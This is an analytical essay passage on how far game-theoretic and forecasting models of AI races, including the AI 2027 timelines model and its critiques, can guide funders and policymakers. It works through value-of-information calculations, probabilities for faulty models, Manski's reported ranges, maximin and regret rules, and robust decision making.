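In one respect, game models are less reliable than scientific theories. A new theory has to account for the evidence that supported the old one, so the old theory usually goes on making good predictions within its familiar range. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, more than a century after Einstein replaced it as a fundamental theory. In a game model, however, a new move can overturn all the old predictions. If someone found a new way to train AI in secret, for example, a pause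 that had held for years could quickly end.

### The argument over the AI 2027 timelines

Forecasts of AI progress that use no game theory have met the same kind of doubt. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group saw no good scenarios that followed events all the way through. To support the scenario's dates, the group also published a model that estimates when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could handle any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

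The simpler version of the model extends a trend that METR had measured in the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, counted by how long people take over them. The forecasters gave a weight of 40% to 45% to the possibility that each doubling of this length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take

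4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The predicted task length therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whether AI systems start with tasks of fifteen minutes or a millionth of a second, so the result comes almost entirely from the shape of the curve.

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, with this curve among its main criticisms. titotal also found two different curves that fit METR's measurements about equally well. One became infinite by 2030, while the other implied that AI systems would be completing tasks of a few months by then. titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

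In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the idea that progress would accelerate. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, no limit on this scale, and it can reach that point in a finite time only if the doublings get faster. This is a reasonable argument for some eventual acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should be 10% faster instead of 2%.

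The forecasters also accepted several corrections. When they fixed problems found by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, the median date for the superhuman coder on Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of its arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters consider revisions of this size normal in a young field.

Their main defence was that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores advanced AI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, and someone who avoids all expensive commitments is assuming that it may be near. *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong post that accepts most of titotal's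 technical criticisms, similarly argues that doing nothing is also a bet, and that people who change careers or delay buying a house because of AI can usually recover if they are wrong.

These arguments show that people can't avoid making some assumption about AI, as Epstein would have expected, but not that this particular model improves the assumption. Lifland says his recent models seem far superior to his earlier guesses, but he can't yet compare either with the outcome. A flawed model can also be worse than none if people trust it too much. For example, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, perhaps the most influential of its time, suggested in 1961 that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

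The best evidence for writing a model down is that titotal found one of the errors by running the calculation backwards to see what it implied about earlier years. The result didn't match the forecasters' own estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research. The forecasters traced most of the mismatch to a mistake in their code, and correcting it alone moved the median date by nine months. Nobody could have checked Lifland's intuition this way, and it would be hard to check most race models this way too, because they use invented payoffs and don't predict what any real developer would have done last year.

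## What a prediction is worth under deep uncertainty

Companies, governments and funders will have to choose between racing, pausing, monitoring and safety work before anyone can check a race model against a real race to superintelligence. They have to decide how much weight to give a prediction from a model that may leave out an important move. The weight it deserves depends partly on how often the model is right and partly on what they would do without it.

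### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities of what might happen, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. A casino running a roulette wheel faces risk, because it knows the odds of each outcome.

People face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. An AI race involves all three problems. Armstrong's model and Stafford's differ on whether a closer race is more dangerous, estimates of the chance of doom vary widely, and nobody can list every move.

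In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) recommend that people under deep uncertainty ask which actions today are consistent with their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. A prediction then matters only as far as it helps somebody choose what to do.

### When a prediction changes a decision

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two projects. Verification work, which would let rival developers check whether the others have paused, is worth 10 if the rivals would reciprocate a pause and 0 if they wouldn't. Safety work is worth 4 either way. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance the rivals would reciprocate, so verification is worth 3 on average and safety work is the better choice. Verification is better only if the chance that they would reciprocate is above 40%.

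Now suppose the funder can consult a game model that predicts whether a joint pause would be stable. If the rivals would reciprocate, the model predicts "stable" 80% of the time. If they wouldn't, it still predicts "stable" 40% of the time. The overall chance of a "stable" prediction is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Reciprocating rivals account for 0.24 of this, so after a "stable" prediction the chance of reciprocation is 0.24/0.52, or about 46%. Verification is then worth about 4.6, and the funder switches to it. After an "unstable" prediction, the chance falls to 12.5% and the funder stays with safety work. The expected result with the model is

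0.52 × 4.615 + 0.48 × 4 = 4.32.

Without the model it was 4. The difference of 0.32 is the value of the model's information and the most the funder should pay for it.

A weaker model might predict "stable" 60% of the time if the rivals would reciprocate and 40% of the time if they wouldn't. A "stable" prediction from this model raises the chance of reciprocation from 30% to about 39%. That is still below the 40% threshold, so the funder pays for safety work whatever the model predicts, and the prediction has no value for this decision.

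| Source of the prediction | How often it is right | Chance of reciprocation after "stable" | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 100% | 100% | 1.8 |
| The 80% and 40% model | 66% | 46% | 0.32 |
| The 60% and 40% model | 60% | 39% | 0 |
| A pessimist who always predicts "unstable" | 70% | Never predicts it | 0 |

The pessimist is right more often than either imperfect model but is no use to the funder, who would have chosen safety work anyway. A prediction's usefulness also depends on what the user already believes. The weaker model is worth 0.22 to a funder who initially puts the chance of reciprocation at 35% instead of 30%.

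Free information can't lower the expected result for a single funder who uses it sensibly, because the funder can always ignore it. But in a game, more information can lead to worse results. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) makes this point about budget forecasts for the US Congress, where better-informed members may adopt strategies that leave them worse off overall. A published forecast that developers will race could have a similar effect in a Stag Hunt by giving each developer less reason to trust the others.

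### Allowing for a faulty model

The funder in this example knows how reliable the model is, but nobody has a record of successes and failures for race models. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to allow for the chance that an argument is faulty. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event X is

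P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader should then put the overall chance at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

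Suppose a game model gives racing a probability of 90%, and there is a 50% chance that the model includes every decisive move, meaning every move that would change the answer. The case where it does contributes 45 percentage points to the overall probability of racing, and the case where it doesn't contributes between 0 and 50, depending on how likely racing is when a decisive move is missing. The overall probability therefore lies between 45% and 95%. To narrow that range, the modeller needs a view about the catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list of possibilities is true.

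Ord and colleagues developed their method for very small probabilities. They note that a slight chance of error hardly matters when an estimate is moderately high, changing 10% to perhaps 10.001%. Race models need the correction even for estimates in this range, because they are much more likely to omit something important.

A model can be sound in this sense without being complete. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the user needs. One inadequate model they describe was used to design Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

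The theory and the calculations can also be wrong. In a race model, the theory is that players choose best replies, and the calculation is the search for an equilibrium. The theory might have an 80% chance of being adequate and the calculation a 97% chance of being correct. If these are independent of each other and of the 50% chance that no decisive move is missing, the model has about a 39% chance of being sound. The range for the probability of racing then widens to 35–96%.

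A second model narrows the range if its faults are independent of the first one's. Suppose two such models each predict racing with 90% probability, and each has a 50% chance of being sound. There is then a 25% chance that both are unsound. If 90% is right whenever at least one is sound, the probability of racing lies between 67.5% and 92.5%. But race models tend to omit the same moves. If both omit the same decisive move, the second model adds nothing and the range is again 45% to 95%.

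The chance that the funder's model is unsound can also make it worthless. Suppose an unsound model predicts "stable" half the time, whatever the rivals would do. If the funder's better model has only a 50% chance of being sound, a "stable" prediction raises the chance of reciprocation to about 38%, which is too low to change the funder's choice. The model is worth consulting only if the funder is at least 61% sure that it is sound.

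### Can the catch-all have a probability?

Some philosophers and economists doubt that anyone can put a probability on possibilities nobody has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, think this depends on what is included in the "catch-all" that stands for those possibilities. They doubt that people can reason about an "objective" catch-all, which covers every possibility people have missed, because that would require grasping the full set of possibilities.

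A "subjective" catch-all covers only what a person suspects they may have left out. People use vague categories like this all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work can take account of "some unusual road incident" without listing every incident that might happen. Steele and Stefánsson think people can give a subjective catch-all a probability and a value in much the same way. Their main example is a policymaker considering a scheme to cool the planet by managing solar radiation. She would prefer to go ahead in every scenario she can describe, but refuses because she thinks the unforeseen effects could be bad enough to outweigh the benefits. Her evidence might be that earlier technological changes had harmful effects nobody foresaw.

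The funder can reason the same way after the better model predicts "stable", when verification is worth 4.6 and safety work 4. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something unlisted happens, in which case safety work is still worth 4. Verification is still the better choice only if it is worth more than about 1.5 in that case. The funder therefore needs a value for the catch-all as well as a probability, much as Halpern and Rêgo's players have to guess what a virtual move is worth.

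One way to fill the gap is to assume that unforeseen events resemble foreseen ones. In *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013), a decision has the same value under an unforeseen event as under similar foreseen events, so a decision-maker allows for surprises by raising the probabilities of events already on the list. This may be reasonable for road accidents, but it is much less convincing for a decisive omitted move, because a move is decisive only if it changes the answer. If racing were as likely with the missing move as without it, the combined answer would go back to 90% and the omission would not matter.

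The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin are more sceptical about calculating with the catch-all. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), they accept that people can have evidence of their own ignorance. Somebody who has repeatedly discovered overlooked possibilities has good reason to expect more. But that person can't calculate a choice's expected payoff while unaware of some of its possible consequences. Grant and Quiggin recommend rules of thumb instead, including versions of the precautionary principle.

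The strong version of their rule avoids any course of action open to unpleasant surprises. They admit that this can be too cautious, so their modified version allows such a course if a fallback limits the damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already objected that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no direction at all, because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. His objection applies to AI races, because both racing and a pause that drives development into secret laboratories could bring unpleasant surprises.

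Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. Impartial altruists want the best consequences for everyone, however distant, but they can describe many outcomes only coarsely. DiGiovanni therefore considers all the plausible ways of putting precise values on those outcomes. One strategy may be better than another under some of these valuations and worse under others, with no good reason to pick one valuation. He concludes that impartial altruists should then suspend judgement about which strategy does more impartial good. If the plausible values of verification in the catch-all lie on both sides of 1.5, a funder who accepts his argument would have no impartial reason to prefer either project.

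The argument that unknown consequences cancel out is less convincing for AI policy than for trivial acts. Ord and colleagues apply it to dropping a pencil, since *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. In AI policy, people have some evidence about which surprises to expect. Once somebody thinks of a new way that verification could backfire, the possible consequences no longer cancel out, and nobody knows how many such discoveries are still to come.

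A better reply, familiar from the dispute over the AI 2027 timelines, is that doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the risk of disaster from AI, argues that people who must choose have to work with rough and contested probabilities. DiGiovanni could still answer that the funder should decide on other grounds. But his argument is weaker against a funder with a limited aim, such as preventing a race over the next five years, because fewer unimagined consequences are relevant to that aim.

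A funder who distrusts any exact probability for the catch-all can still work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose verification would be worth nothing in the catch-all and safety work would still be worth 4. Then, after a "stable" prediction, a catch-all probability of just over 13% is enough to make safety work the better choice. Judging whether the true probability is above or below 13% is easier than estimating it exactly.

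### Reporting a range

Manski has argued for decades that analysts should report ranges when their evidence doesn't support a single number. Under his "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. In his view, analysts make strong assumptions anyway because clients and the public reward definite answers. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson demanded a single number instead.

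One of Manski's examples is a dispute over American drug policy in the 1990s. A RAND study estimated that reducing cocaine consumption by 1% would cost an extra $783 million through controls in the countries where cocaine came from, but only $34 million through treatment. A rival study by the Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of intercepting cocaine near its source at a few tens of millions. Officials and politicians quoted whichever study suited them. A committee that Manski chaired found neither study to be a sound basis for policy, although it thought the RAND study offered a coherent way to think about the cocaine market. A race model can likewise offer a coherent way to think about AI development without giving usable numbers.

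For such disputes, Manski recommends "layered" analysis, which starts with weak assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. He and Daniel Nagin used it to study young offenders in Utah. Without assumptions about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending least likely, the data suggested that confining every offender would lead to more reoffending than treating them all outside institutions. If judges confined the offenders they considered riskier, the data suggested the opposite, so readers could see which assumption they were disagreeing about.

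The prediction that gave racing 90%, from a model with a 50% chance of lacking no decisive move, looks like this in layers:

| Assumption about racing if a decisive move is missing | Probability of racing |
|---|---|
| None | 45% to 95% |
| It is no more likely than the model predicts | 45% to 90% |
| It is also at least half as likely as the model predicts | 67.5% to 90% |
| It is exactly as likely as the model predicts | 90% |

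Sometimes a range is enough to settle a decision. If the funder thinks the chance of reciprocation is between 20% and 35%, verification is worth between 2 and 3.5, and safety work is better across the whole range. A range of 20% to 50% doesn't settle the decision, and a single figure of 30% would have hidden that. Manski warns that false certainty can also hide the value of further research. For example, a funder who is certain that rivals won't reciprocate has no reason to consult even a good model.

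In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) also criticises the custom of choosing the simplest theory that fits the data. He knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he asks whether choosing them leads to better decisions. So Armstrong's model doesn't deserve more trust than Stafford's just because it is simpler. But a range that covers both models can still be too narrow. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought there were probably many other hypotheses that human minds are unable to conceive.

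### Choosing without probabilities

When a range doesn't settle a decision, the funder can use a rule that needs no probabilities. Under the maximin rule, the funder chooses the option with the best worst case. Under the minimax regret rule, the funder works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in each possible situation, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

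| | Rivals reciprocate | Rivals don't | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Safety work** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Safety work has the better worst case, so maximin favours it. If the funder chooses safety work and the rivals would have reciprocated, the funder gets 4 instead of 10, a regret of 6. If the funder chooses verification and the rivals don't reciprocate, the regret is 4. Minimax regret therefore favours verification.

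Neither rule uses the 30% estimate, but with these two options, maximin gives the same answer as assuming the rivals certainly won't reciprocate, and minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming an even chance that they will. These are strange assumptions if the funder has good evidence that the chance is about 5%. The rules make more sense when people have no evidence they trust, or when several funders can't agree on a probability.

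The regret rule favors splitting the money between the projects if the funder can divide it and each project's value is proportional to its share. Putting 60% into verification and 40% into safety work gives a regret of 2.4 whether or not the rivals reciprocate, which is lower than the largest regret from funding either project alone. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of methods for turning data into policy advice, describes regret rules for cases where the data don't settle whether a policy helps or harms.

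### Searching for ways a plan can fail

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, also avoids relying on a single forecast. Analysts begin with a plan and use a computer to test it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. Analysts using the method aim for a plan that works acceptably across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan for any one of them.

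Game models can supply the conditions to search for. Suppose the funder wants to support a conditional pause between two governments. In the August 2026 game, such a pause survives only if the response to cheating comes quickly enough. Let *q* again be the probability of doom, *W* the gain from winning, *D* the loss from doom and *t* the delay, from 0 (at once) to 1 (never). On the same assumptions as before, a side that breaks the pause gets

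−*qD* + *t*(1 − *q*)*W*.

Keeping the pause gives 0, so the plan fails if

*t* > *qD* / ((1 − *q*)*W*).

The funder can now vary the assumptions and see how slow a response the pause can survive:

| Probability of doom | Doom as bad as winning is good | Doom three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.67 | Any delay |

The longest detection delay a pause can survive depends on the less worried government's estimate of the probability of doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, and one government puts that probability at 40% and the other at 5%, inspectors have to keep the delay below about 0.05. The funder could pay for faster detection, or for research that might persuade the sceptical government of the danger. Raising that government's estimate from 5% to 10% would double the delay the pause can survive. The funder could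 also decide in advance to stop paying for verification if trials show that inspectors are too slow.

The funder uses the game only to find out what could go wrong, so the game doesn't need to predict whether the governments will pause. The funder can also add conditions, such as false alarms and sabotage, from other models and from role-playing.

An omitted move matters less when a funder uses a model to find ways a plan could fail than when the model is used to make a forecast. The omission may hide one way for the plan to fail, but the funder can still deal with the others. Some of those may be false alarms, because an omitted move could also prevent a failure. For example, a leader might keep a pause going by sharing technology, even when detection is slow.

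### Possibilities missing from the search

All of these methods search only among possibilities that somebody has listed. Adding an option can change what the regret rule recommends, even if the funder doesn't choose that option. Suppose the funder remembers that the money could also pay for lobbying, which is worth 9 if the rivals won't reciprocate and 0 if they will. The largest regret from verification rises from 4 to 9, because lobbying does so much better than verification if the rivals don't reciprocate. The largest regret from safety work stays at 6, and lobbying's is 10. Adding lobbying therefore switches the rule's recommendation from verification to safety work.

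Maximin won't switch between the original two options in this way when another option is added, but it can when a scenario is added. Suppose the safety work might help reckless developers build more powerful systems, and that in this scenario it would be worth −2 and verification 0. Safety work now has the worse worst case, so maximin favours verification, however unlikely the new scenario is.

Robust decision making has the same weakness, because a computer can combine the listed assumptions in millions of ways without adding a new kind of move. Steele and Stefánsson see scenario planning as a way to cover the range of possibilities at least roughly, so that later discoveries only fill in details. They warn that it can fail if those details matter more than the planners expected, or if a discovery falls outside the range.

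Analysts can lengthen the list by asking others to criticise it. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two criticise each other in turn. That should catch some omissions, but critics can't list everything either.

A fallback can protect against some of the rest, as in the modified rule of Grant and Quiggin. Suppose the funder can end a failing verification project early and spend the remaining money on safety work worth 3. Verification then yields 10 or 3 instead of 10 or 0, and with a 30% chance of reciprocation it is worth

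0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1.

This is better than the 4.32 the funder could expect by consulting the better model without a fallback. The fallback also works if the project fails because of a move nobody listed, as long as the funder notices in time and the move doesn't make the safety work useless too. It can't help with an irreversible decision, such as releasing an AI system that its developers can't shut down.
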